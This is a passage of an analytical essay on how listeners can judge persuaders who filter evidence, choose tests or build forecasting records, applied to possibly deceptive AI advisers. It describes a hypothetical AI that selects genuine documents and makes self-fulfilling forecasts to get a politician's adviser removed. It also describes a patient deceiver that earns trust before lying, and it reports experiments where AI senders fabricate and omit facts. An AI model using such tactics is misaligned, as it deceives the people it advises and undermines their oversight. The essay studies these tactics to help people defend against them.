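One response to Demski's theorem was that the mathematician ignores where the theorems come from. If someone hands you ten red balls from a ball pit, what you learn about the other balls depends on whether they picked at random or looked for red ones.

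Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) makes the point with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

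| The speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Pick three flips before looking, and report them | 89% |
| Report three heads if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head | 6% |

A head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so three heads on flips picked in advance give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. Under the last rule, the report also implies that the other seven flips were tails, which lowers the ratio to 1/16. Under the middle rule, the listener learns only that there were at least three heads. A coin that favours tails gives at least three heads about 70% of the time, and one that favours heads nearly always does, so the ratio is only 1.4. The listener should update on the fact that a speaker following a particular rule made the report, not just on the three heads.

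*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes Sam Eisenstat's way of building a version of this into the mathematician. Eisenstat's mathematician imagines that nature reveals sentences one at a time by drawing them from a fixed lottery. Every sentence has some chance of being drawn each time, but nature discards any that contradict earlier draws under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever comes up. When someone proves a theorem, the mathematician updates on that sentence having come up at that point in the sequence.

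Suppose φ and its negation each have a 0.1% chance in any draw. As long as both are consistent with everything drawn so far, either could come up next, so a persuader can't push the probability of φ below 0.1% or above 99.9%. Eisenstat's mathematician also settles on the same beliefs in the long run whatever order the theorems come in. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up from February 2018, extends the method to other tests of consistency.

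These bounds would still allow a persuader to move the mathematician's belief in φ from 0.2% to 99.8%, which is enough to change almost any decision. Most sentences have far looser bounds. The chances in the lottery must add up to 100%, so at most 100 of the infinitely many sentences of arithmetic can have a floor of 1% or higher. The guarantee about order applies only in the long run, and the final beliefs can still depend on which theorems the persuader never shows. The lottery is also fixed, so the mathematician never learns that anyone is selecting the theorems. After a thousand theorems chosen to make φ seem unlikely, they still expect the next one to come from the same lottery.

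### Can a listener learn how the speaker selects?

In March 2020, Demski argued that a listener who runs on a computer can't be both a good Bayesian and fully open-minded about an honest speaker. His listener gives some probability to every program that might be generating the speaker's statements, and becomes certain of anything the speaker asserts. The listener's beliefs are also minimally consistent, meaning that the probabilities of X and not-X never add up to more than 100%.

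Suppose the speaker is following a simple program that will eventually list every theorem of arithmetic. The listener starts by giving this a probability of, say, 1%. If each correct prediction doubles the odds, seven of them raise the probability to 56%. Because the program lists every theorem, the listener must now think it more than 50% likely that the speaker will eventually assert any given theorem T. Since they trust the speaker, they must also give T a probability of more than 50%, and its negation less than 50%. The listener's probabilities now separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. A listener who runs on a computer therefore cannot be open-minded, trusting and consistent all at once.

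One commenter asked why the listener couldn't believe that the speaker is listing theorems but be wrong about which statements are theorems. Demski replied that the hypothesis is a specific program, which determines every statement in advance. Someone who gives the program a probability of 56% must give each of its outputs at least that probability.

Another objection was that the result comes from requiring the listener to foresee everything a program will ever output, even though people can ordinarily know a rule without knowing all its consequences, and that it has little to do with honesty or selection. Demski answered that Bayesian probability doesn't distinguish between what a hypothesis implies and what the listener has worked out from it. But he accepted that the argument is better seen as a limit on adding this kind of learning to Eisenstat's method. The objection seems right, and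 it makes the result less worrying in practice. For example, a car buyer can know that the seller would rather not mention rust without predicting every word of the sales pitch.

### When silence counts against the speaker

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a case in which the listener does know the speaker's motives. A salesman earns a larger commission the more the buyer purchases. He can hide facts about the product but can't misreport them, for instance because the buyer can test what he reports. Milgrom proved that the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase if the buyer acts in their own interest and can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

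Suppose used cars have quality scores from 1 to 10, all equally common, and every seller has a certificate that proves the score. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would expect an average car, with a score of 5.5. Sellers with scores of 6 or more would then do better by showing theirs. The cars of the silent sellers would now average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. That would cut the average to 2, so the sellers with a 3 would join them, followed by those with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 would have no reason to show theirs, so buyers would know that a silent seller's car scores 1. Economists call this process unraveling. It protects the buyer through what Milgrom calls extreme skepticism, the assumption that a seller who withholds something is hiding the worst.

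Real sellers and managers do keep secrets. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, even when doing so would not hurt the firm's future earnings. In his model, the manager may have no information, and investors can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unraveling also fails in several later models when the listener is unsure how much evidence the speaker has and the speaker can't prove that they have no more.

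In the car market, suppose half of the sellers never had an inspection and can't prove it. Of 100 sellers, 50 have no certificate, and their cars average 5.5. The other 50 have certificates, five at each score. If the 20 with scores from 1 to 4 stay silent, the silent sellers' cars average

(50 × 5.5 + 20 × 2.5) / 70 ≈ 4.6.

Buyers now expect a car to score 4.6 if its seller shows no certificate. A seller with a 5 therefore still gains by showing the certificate, but a seller with a 4 does better by hiding it, so the unraveling stops there. The buyers' estimate is right on average, but someone who buys a car that scores 1 from a silent seller overestimates its score by 3.6 points.

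*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unraveling can also fail because disclosure costs money or because the evidence only partly proves the claim. Milgrom stated that his result requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A verification gate checks what someone submits, but it can rarely check whether they have reported everything they know. In medicine, public registers of trials make this partly checkable and help reveal publication bias, but there is no register of everything a persuader has read.

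Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A similar limit matters when people talk to AI systems, because the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made more claims than most people would have time to check. People who can check only a few claims should also consider who chose them.

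### Honest results from a chosen test

Even if the law forced speakers to report everything they find, they could still choose what to look for. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, but must report the full result of any investigation honestly. The prosecutor influences the judge by choosing the investigation, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call.

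Without any investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with a test that every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent defendants fail. The test could be whether the defendant was in town that night, if every guilty defendant was and 3 in 7 innocent defendants happened to be.

| Of 100 defendants | Fail the test | Pass the test |
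|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |
| Probability of guilt | 50% | 0% |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of every 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty. Nobody has lied to her or hidden a result, and she understands why the prosecutor chose this test. Her beliefs are correct on average. For each defendant, there is a 60% chance that she will put the probability of guilt at 50% and a 40% chance that she will put it at zero, which averages to the original 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this average is the only restriction that rational updating places on the persuader, who can design a test to produce any spread of beliefs that preserves it.

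The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. She would have been right in 70 of 100 cases by acquitting everyone, and she is still right in 70, with 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals. But she now sends 30 innocent people to prison instead of letting 30 guilty people go free.

A stricter judge would limit the damage. If she convicted only at a probability of 90%, the prosecutor would need a test that only about 3 of the 70 innocent defendants fail. She would then convict about 33 people in all, which is still more than if the prosecutor revealed the plain truth. Robertson finds that the prosecutor gains even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting innocent people, provided that the prosecutor doesn't underestimate how averse she is.

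According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, the persuader generally gains if the listener would not do what the persuader wants by default and a small change in belief would not change what the listener does. Many rules that require a certain level of evidence before anyone acts meet these conditions, such as a rule to dismiss an adviser once disloyalty becomes more likely than not. A persuader who knows the threshold can look for a test whose result will just reach it. If the judge chose the investigation, the prosecutor would lose this advantage, even though each result would be checked in the same way.

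### What AI senders do when claims become checkable

These models assume ideally rational players. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests how AI models play a similar game, called MixTalk. A sender knows the attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and writes a message about them. A receiver reads the message, checks some of the claims, and then estimates all the attributes. Each check lowers the receiver's score. There are 12 attributes in the small version and 24 in the large one. The receiver has tools for checking half of them, but can use those tools at most 2 to 8 times, depending on the game. The sender wants the receiver to be accurate about some attributes and to overestimate others. The sender's score drops with each claim it makes, and drops further if the receiver catches it lying.

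Five models played both sender and receiver against one another. The researchers then varied how much the receiver could check, using Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. They distinguish fabrication, which is misstating something checkable, from exaggeration, which is misstating something uncheckable.

| Version | What the receiver can check | What the sender does |
|---|---|---|
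| Cheap talk | Nothing | Fabricates and exaggerates much more |
| MixTalk | Some claims, at a cost | Mixes all three methods |
| Disclosure | Everything the sender states | Rarely fabricates, but leaves out unfavourable attributes |

Checking every claim helped the receiver, although the sender still tried to mislead it. GPT-5-mini estimated the attributes most accurately in the disclosure version and least accurately in the cheap-talk version, where it also became more suspicious of true claims. In this experiment at least, selected truths did less damage than lies. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and the cheap-talk version also made claims free for the sender, so checkability may not explain the whole difference.

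In the large version of the full tournament, the five senders omitted between 50% and 77% of the attributes, weighted by how much each mattered to them. Receivers barely penalised these omissions. On average, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini estimated the missing attributes at almost exactly what they would have guessed before reading the message. This is far from Milgrom's extreme skepticism, but it may still be sensible. A sender in MixTalk could leave out a good attribute to save the cost of claiming it, so silence is ambiguous, much as Dye described.

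A checker can also notice an omission and still be misled by it. Mahmud and colleagues introduce the game with an example in which a sender submits a medical insurance claim that includes a lab test and a diagnosis but omits the patient's risk factors. The screening agent checks some of the claims and notices the gap, but wrongly takes it as a sign of more severe complaints and assesses the insurance claim too favourably.

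Being good at persuasion did not make a model good at resisting it. Gemini 3 Flash was the best receiver overall but a weak sender, while Kimi K2 Thinking was the second-best sender and the second-worst receiver. GPT-4.1-mini was the worst at both. Receivers could also have chosen better what to check. The researchers gave the Grok receiver a spending limit and statistics on which claims the most successful receivers had checked. In the large version, this cut its spending on checks by 19% and narrowed its gap with the best receivers by 24%, measured against the sender it did worst against.

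### What the listener needs to know besides the claim

The strength of the three genuine documents as evidence against the politician's adviser can depend heavily on how the AI searched for them. Suppose each decision by a loyal adviser has a 5% chance of looking suspicious afterwards, and each decision by a disloyal one has a 50% chance, independently of the others. If the AI looked at only three decisions and all three were suspicious, each multiplies the odds of disloyalty by 10, and together they multiply them by 1,000. If it searched a longer record and would have shown three suspicious decisions whenever it found at least that many, the documents establish only that the record contains at least three. The table assumes a 5% probability of disloyalty before the documents are considered.

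| Decisions searched | Chance that a loyal adviser has at least three suspicious ones | Likelihood ratio | Probability of disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 98% |
| 20 | 8% | 13 | 41% |
| 60 | 58% | 1.7 | 8% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 1.0 | 5% |

The documents are equally genuine in every row. The politician also needs to know how many decisions the AI searched and what it was looking for, but the documents show neither. A verification gate could require the persuader to describe the search, but that description would also need checking. If nobody can check it, the politician has to estimate the size of the search from what the AI could have read, since an AI with access to twenty years of email could probably find three damning messages about anyone.

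The politician should also ask who chose the test and what result would have counted in the adviser's favour. If the AI proposes an audit of the adviser's missed meetings, the result may be accurate but weak evidence of disloyalty, because loyal advisers miss meetings too. It would be harder for the AI to slant an audit that the politician designed, or that the adviser's defenders helped design, towards a particular conclusion.

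Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore all unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows the strongest evidence for their own side has no reason to suspect that an opponent is hiding more of it, so the opponent's facts still count. The danger is greatest for someone who first hears about a subject from one side only. The politician is somewhere in between. After years of working with the adviser, the politician can remember good advice that the AI left out, but doesn't know what else is in the adviser's email.

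## Forecasting records as a condition for belief

A forecaster has to commit before anyone knows the answer, so a persuader who makes forecasts can't choose events after seeing which ones suit their case. A listener who uses forecasting records as a verification gate gives weight to a source's claims only after comparing enough of its past forecasts with what happened. The listener has to decide how to score the forecasts, how many to collect, and which new claims the record supports.

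### Scoring a record

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards them for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast rain for the same 20 days, and ten of the days turn out wet.

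| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% every day | Yes | 0.25 |
| Informed | 90% on ten days, of which nine are wet, and 10% on the other ten, of which one is wet | Yes | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 100% and 0% on those same days | No | 0.10 |

When the informed forecaster says 90%, each wet day adds (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and the one dry day in ten adds 0.9², or 0.81. The average over the ten days is 0.09, and the 10% days give the same result. The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated but knows only that half of all days are wet.

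The Brier score also makes honesty the best policy for anyone who cares only about their score. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it. Scores on different questions are therefore hard to compare, and anyone can get a perfect score by predicting sunrises. The listener should choose the questions, or compare forecasters who answered the same ones.

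ForecastBench is a public benchmark that compares AI systems with people. It adjusts scores for difficulty and converts them to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier). A perfect forecaster gets 100 and, as Epoch AI explains, an uninformed guess gets 50. Without the difficulty adjustment, the three rain forecasters would get 50, 70 and 68.

### How long a record must be

Suppose a listener wants to distinguish a source that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of mistaking the worse source for the better one and an 80% chance of recognising the better one. By the normal approximation, this takes about 83 independent questions, and a source passes if it gets at least 73 right. The better source is then nearly 20 times as likely to pass as the worse one. With the same error rates, distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 280 questions, and 90% from 89% about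 5,900.

Few records contain that many independent questions. Forecasts about one country's inflation, unemployment and interest rates may succeed or fail together. If 83 questions come in groups of ten, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much evidence as 15 independent ones.

Rare events make the problem worse. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) considers a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Until a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who always says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%, and there is about an even chance that the first catastrophe takes more than 34 years. Even after it happens, their Brier scores barely differ. The correct forecaster scores 0.0004 points worse in each quiet year and about 0.04 points better in the year of the catastrophe, which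 makes up for 99 quiet years. A source could therefore build an excellent record by always predicting that nothing will change, without knowing anything about the events that matter most.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where a score below zero means the professionals did better.

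| Tournament | Bot team's score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The best individual professionals still had an edge over the bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring 2026, and four did in the summer. But the professional and bot teams are now too close for a tournament of this length to show which is better. Metaculus had 99 shared questions in the spring, and the 95% confidence interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.9 to 2.4, which includes zero. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by wider margins.

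ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for how hard the different questions were. The Metaculus results avoid this problem because the people and bots there forecast the same events in the same season. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters do best in teams. This is a real limitation, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts.

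ForecastBench also shows how well a forecaster can score by copying the crowd. Half its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and most entrants see the crowd's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that submitting that probability unchanged would score 70.9 on the index. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying would have. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's best system 76.6, but after allowing for the number of entries tested, no entry clearly beat the crowd probability it was shown. The benchmark's own AI models typically scored 51.5 without the crowd's probability, barely above an uninformed guess, and 68.1 with it. A listener who saw only the 68.1 would badly overestimate how well those models could forecast a question that no crowd had considered.

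### Staying calibrated without knowing anything

A forecaster who copies others relies on their knowledge, but Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run with no information about what is coming. Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives a simple version in which the forecaster always puts the chance of rain at either 25% or 75%. To pass, the forecaster needs it to rain, in the long run, on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days.

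Let a be the number of wet days minus dry days among the days with a 25% forecast. Let b be the number of dry days minus wet days among those with a 75% forecast. The forecaster needs to stop both from becoming large compared with the total number of days, and does so by following these rules:

- If b is zero or less, say 75%.
- Otherwise, if a is zero or less, say 25%.
- If both are positive, say 25% with probability b/(a + b), and 75% the rest of the time.

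Suppose a is 6 and b is 2, so that a² + b² is 40. The forecaster says 25% with probability 1/4. If it rains, either a rises to 7, with probability 1/4, or b falls to 1, with probability 3/4, so the new sum of squares averages 41. If it stays dry, either a falls to 5, with probability 1/4, or b rises to 3, with probability 3/4, and the average is again 41.

If negative values count as zero, the sum never grows by more than 1 a day on average. After 10,000 days it averages at most 10,000, so a and b are typically no more than about 100, or 1% of the days. The method works even if an enemy controls the weather and has seen every earlier forecast, as long as the enemy can't see today's random choice before deciding whether it rains. Foster and Vohra's theorem also covers finer scales, such as forecasts to the nearest 10%.

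This forecaster would do badly on the Brier score. If half the days in each group are wet, the score is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every day. But a listener who insists on a low Brier score would wrongly reject some experts. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can't expect to score better than 0.25, even though they know everything there is to know about the coin.

### A general limit on testing forecasters

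In 2003, Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can have a high chance of passing any test that meets two conditions. The test must always reach a verdict in finite time, and an expert who reports the true probabilities must pass with at least some high probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are. Each forecaster submits a complete theory, which gives a probability for every possible sequence of events. An ignorant forecaster can pick a theory at random in a way that makes their probability of passing as close to 95% as they like, whatever sequence of events occurs.

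The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could report them and pass 95% of the time. A minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster can go first and still pass almost as often, whatever nature does, by choosing a theory at random from a suitable distribution.

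Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, gives an example of how a bluffer might pass a forecasting test. Suppose a forecaster passes if their theory gave the outcome a higher probability than a benchmark did. For ten coin tosses, the benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences the same probability. The bluffer picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. This beats the benchmark unless the chosen sequence comes up, so the bluffer passes 99.9% of the time. Requiring a wide margin over the benchmark would stop the trick, but it would also reject an expert whenever the benchmark was nearly right.

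Later results extend the theorem to more realistic tests. Olszewski and Sandroni covered tests that evaluate a theory at each date without considering what it predicts for later dates. Shmaya covered tests that use only the forecasts made along the way, so the forecaster never has to state a full theory. All these results assume a single forecaster who knows the test in advance and can randomise, and a tester who assumes nothing about how the world works. The theorems prove that a bluffing strategy exists, but it may be too hard to compute.

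### Tests that a bluffer can fail

Testers can avoid the theorem's result by dropping one of its assumptions, most practically by testing several forecasters together. In 2008, Feinberg and Stewart proposed a test called cross-calibration, which checks each forecaster separately on the days when the others gave a particular forecast. For example, the cautious and informed rain forecasters above are both calibrated, but on the ten days when the informed one said 90%, the cautious one said 50%, and it rained on nine of them. Over a long record with the same pattern, the cautious forecaster fails and the informed one passes.

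Feinberg and Stewart proved that a true expert passes this test whatever the others do, and that if a true expert is present, ignorant forecasters fail in all but an exceptional set of cases. The listener therefore needs at least one true expert among the competitors. Two copies of the same AI model would not help, because they would rarely disagree. Two models that coordinate their forecasts would not help either.

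Another way is to limit the theories that forecasters may submit. Suppose everyone knows that a coin's chance of landing heads is fixed and is one of 100 possible values. After enough tosses to tell the values apart, an expert who knows the right one will almost certainly pass. A bluffer can only guess, and can't guarantee more than about a 1% chance of passing. Pomatto proves that such a limit works when an observer suitably unsure which permitted theory is true would make forecasts very different from those of every permitted theory. In the coin example, the observer's forecasts change as the tosses come in, whereas each permitted theory gives the same forecast for every toss.

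The best test is then to compare the forecaster's theory with that observer's forecasts. Somebody still has to justify the list of permitted theories. Physics can sometimes provide one, but politics has no comparable list, and a persuader who helped write one could leave out the true theory.

Asking for a full theory in advance helps if the tester also stops requiring a verdict in finite time. It is not enough alone, because Sandroni's theorem already assumes such a theory. Pomatto describes a test based on swans. For each theory, the tester finds a number n large enough that the theory gives less than a 5% chance to seeing n white swans in a row and a black one later. The tester rejects the theory if exactly that happens, so a true expert fails less than 5% of the time. A bluffer who picks at random from a finite list of theories will certainly fail if the first black swan appears late enough,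 because that refutes every theory on the list. But if the swans stay white, the tester can never declare a pass. This kind of test is therefore of little use for a verification gate, which must at some point either allow or block a change of belief.

These theorems are a good reason to distrust calibration on its own, but less of a reason to distrust someone who has repeatedly beaten well-informed rivals on questions that a neutral party chose. A bluffer would have to forecast better than informed people as well as pass the calibration test.

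### A truthful record from a patient enemy

A source can also know the answers and be waiting for the right moment to lie. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser whose motives the listener doesn't know. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener makes a series of decisions, some more important than others, and learns after each one whether the advice was accurate. An enemy who lies gains on that decision but loses the listener's trust. He may therefore give accurate advice for a while and then, in Sobel's phrase, "cash in on his reputation".

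Suppose an enemy adviser could gain 1 by lying about each of the first three decisions and 20 by lying about the fourth. Lying early would gain 1 but forfeit the chance to gain 20, so a patient enemy tells the truth three times. A friend would have given the same three answers, so the answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence of whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy.

A clean record is stronger evidence that an adviser is a friend the more often an enemy would have lied when answering the same questions. In the table's example, the listener starts out 50% sure that the adviser is a friend, a friend is always right, and the adviser gives 20 correct answers in a row.

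| How often an enemy would lie on each question | Chance of an enemy giving 20 correct answers | Probability that the adviser is a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |
| One time in 10 | 12% | 89% |
| One time in 100 | 82% | 55% |
| Never | 100% | 50% |

In the case shown in the last row, asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help. Two hundred correct answers would show that the adviser is extremely knowledgeable but would still leave the listener at 50%.

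Being right at first can be an effective way to gain people's trust and then mislead them. Among students in Jones and colleagues' experiment who had seen an assistant proved right, most gave in when it then argued for a wrong answer. The politician's AI also gained trust by warning about the infrastructure bill, but an enemy planning to remove the human adviser would willingly have given the same warning.

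Sobel's model still allows advisers to earn trust. Accurate advice is good evidence of friendship when it is valuable to the listener, because an enemy gives up something by providing it. A listener should therefore give most weight to past answers on questions where an enemy would have gained by lying. They could also ask some important questions to which they secretly know the answers. An enemy who can't tell these from the real ones risks exposure with every important lie. Such tests would be hard to arrange against an AI that knows more than the listener, and impossible for a decision that comes up only once.

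### Extending trust to questions nobody can check

Many people hope that a good forecasting record will support trust on questions with no agreed answer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest an AI system could build a strong record on forecasts and hard reasoning problems that people can later verify. They think the resulting trust "could even generalise to more controversial and less easily verifiable domains."

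The researcher Carl Shulman gave a more detailed proposal in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers would write down rules of good reasoning, such as checking whether one would reach the same conclusion if the political sides were swapped. They would test different sets of rules by having AI systems follow them on questions with known answers, and keep a set that does well. The set should be small and simple, so that nobody can slip the desired answers into it. The researchers would next train an AI to deceive them while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until the AI could no longer do so. They would then apply the rules to contested questions.

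Shulman's best example of a rule that has proved itself is that some journals now decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its results, which stops researchers from choosing their hypothesis afterwards. He says that only about half of studies in leading journals replicate, but studies accepted this way replicate about as often as they should. He also expects that if rival political parties each trained their own AI systems for accuracy, the systems would agree on many disputed facts. This agreement would be strong evidence for people who don't trust any one developer.

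One difficulty is that a record on ten-year forecasts takes ten years to build, and developers replace their AI models every few months. Even ForecastBench, which uses much shorter questions, ranks a new system on its main leaderboard only after 50 days. A record also covers only one system, so a listener has to judge how much of it applies to the next version.

Testers can save time by training a model only on material from before a certain date and asking it what happened next. Shulman suggests using this method to check whether a system could have predicted quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900. But he points out that there is only one history to test against. Millions of people's lives provide many nearly independent questions, but there is only one world economy, so questions about it are related. A model that learns from its mistakes about the 2008 recession also learns a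 lot about unemployment in 2009. Such tests can check a few large forecasts, but not the 83 independent ones that even a rough comparison needs.

It is also unclear how far forecasting skill transfers from short-term to long-term questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* notes that people who practise on short-term questions learn to expect less change than the news suggests. That habit may mislead them when they forecast decades ahead, and they may not know they have it.

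Scott Alexander faced this problem in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked two leading AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the range in which these systems are reliable. His reason is that AI specialists have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. He admits that his decision looks bad, because he had just criticised people who would refuse to trust AI forecasters. A forecasting record doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't show which questions are outside the forecaster's reliable range.

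Sobel's model raises what seems to me the most serious objection for a listener who fears deceit.

An enemy who lies about checkable questions eventually loses the listener's trust, so a patient enemy would start lying on contested questions that can't be checked, where it may never be caught. Its record on other questions would give no warning. Moral questions are an extreme case, since no adviser has a record of settled answers to them.

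Shulman's plan to train an AI to deceive the researchers partly answers this objection. If a capable AI trying to deceive them can't get a false answer past their rules on questions they can check, the rules might also work on other questions. But researchers can find the weak points in their rules only where they know the right answers. Shulman calls the ability to verify that an AI is honest potentially "an absolutely critical linchpin", and hopes that researchers will be able to examine what a model internally represents as true. This would give them evidence about the AI's motives, which a forecasting record mostly can't provide.

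### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even on checkable questions, a forecaster can build a good record by causing the events they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the public hears a forecast below 20%, and a 90% chance if it hears a higher one, because depositors then withdraw their money. A forecaster who says 5% about many such banks will be calibrated, and so will one who says 90%, although the second forecaster causes most of the failures they predict.

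Other forecasts make what they predict less likely, because people respond by taking precautions. Suppose an outbreak is 80% likely if the official forecast is 50% or less, and 10% likely if the forecast is higher. No published forecast can be correct, because any forecast up to 50% is too low and any higher one is too high. A health agency that gave useful warnings would therefore seem less knowledgeable from its record than it was.

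The politician's AI could exploit the first effect. It might forecast an 80% chance that the adviser will leave within a year. The politician stops inviting the adviser to meetings, the adviser resigns, and the AI's record improves, without anybody tampering with how the forecast is settled. Sealing forecasts until the events are over would prevent this, but then nobody could use them to make decisions. A compromise is to count only sealed forecasts towards the record and treat published ones as advice.

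### Conditional forecasts that never resolve

Most advice forecasts what would happen under each of the listener's options, but only the forecast for the option they choose can be checked. Suppose the AI says that if the adviser stays, there is a 70% chance of a damaging leak within six months. If the politician believes this and dismisses the adviser, nobody can score the forecast. A more persuasive warning is therefore less likely to be tested, and less likely to hurt the AI's record if it is wrong.

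A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still lead to a bad decision. Alexander imagines Democrats choosing between two presidential candidates, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A forecaster might reason that the party would nominate Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, mainly in an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans anyway. The forecaster would give her a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Newsom 50%, even though Newsom would be the stronger candidate in any situation. The table shows one set of numbers that would produce this result.

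| Nominee | Chance of winning in a crisis | Chance of winning without one | Chance of a crisis, given the nomination | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | 95% | 47% | 6% | 50% |
| Ocasio-Cortez | 92% | 40% | 96% | 90% |

Both forecasts are correct, but a party that nominated Ocasio-Cortez because of them would lower its chance of winning, since her nomination is a sign of a crisis and doesn't cause one.

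Alexander suggests asking an AI forecaster what effect each nomination would have, and the company FutureSearch added this feature after seeing a draft of his essay. But he accepts that there is no ironclad way to grade the answers, so anyone who trusts them is again relying on the forecaster's record on other questions. When a decision comes up many times, people can choose between the options by lottery. Forecasts about both options can then be checked, and the choice gives no information about the circumstances. A hospital can do this with two drugs, but a party nominates only one presidential candidate every four years.

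## Reproducible demonstrations as a condition for belief

When people can repeat a demonstration, they can test a claim without judging whoever made it, but they can easily misread what the result shows. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. Strangers could get correct answers from him without his owner there, and a panel of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who didn't know the answers, and Hans failed. He had been responding to small, unconscious movements that people made when he reached the right number.

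The early demonstrations showed that Hans tapped correct answers, but not that he could do so in untested conditions or that he was doing arithmetic. Anyone designing a verification gate that accepts demonstrations has to specify whether a pass supports the claim that an effect occurs, that it occurs outside the tested conditions, or that the proposed explanation is right.

### A 1997 clock time that anyone can check

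ECDSA, a widely used method for signing digital messages, relies on equations called elliptic curves. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves, each with a 20-byte seed. A scrambling function called a hash turns the seed into a number that defines the curve. Because nobody can easily reverse the hash, the designers couldn't have picked a weak curve and then found a seed to match, but they could have tried many seeds until one produced a weak curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that suspicion was reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

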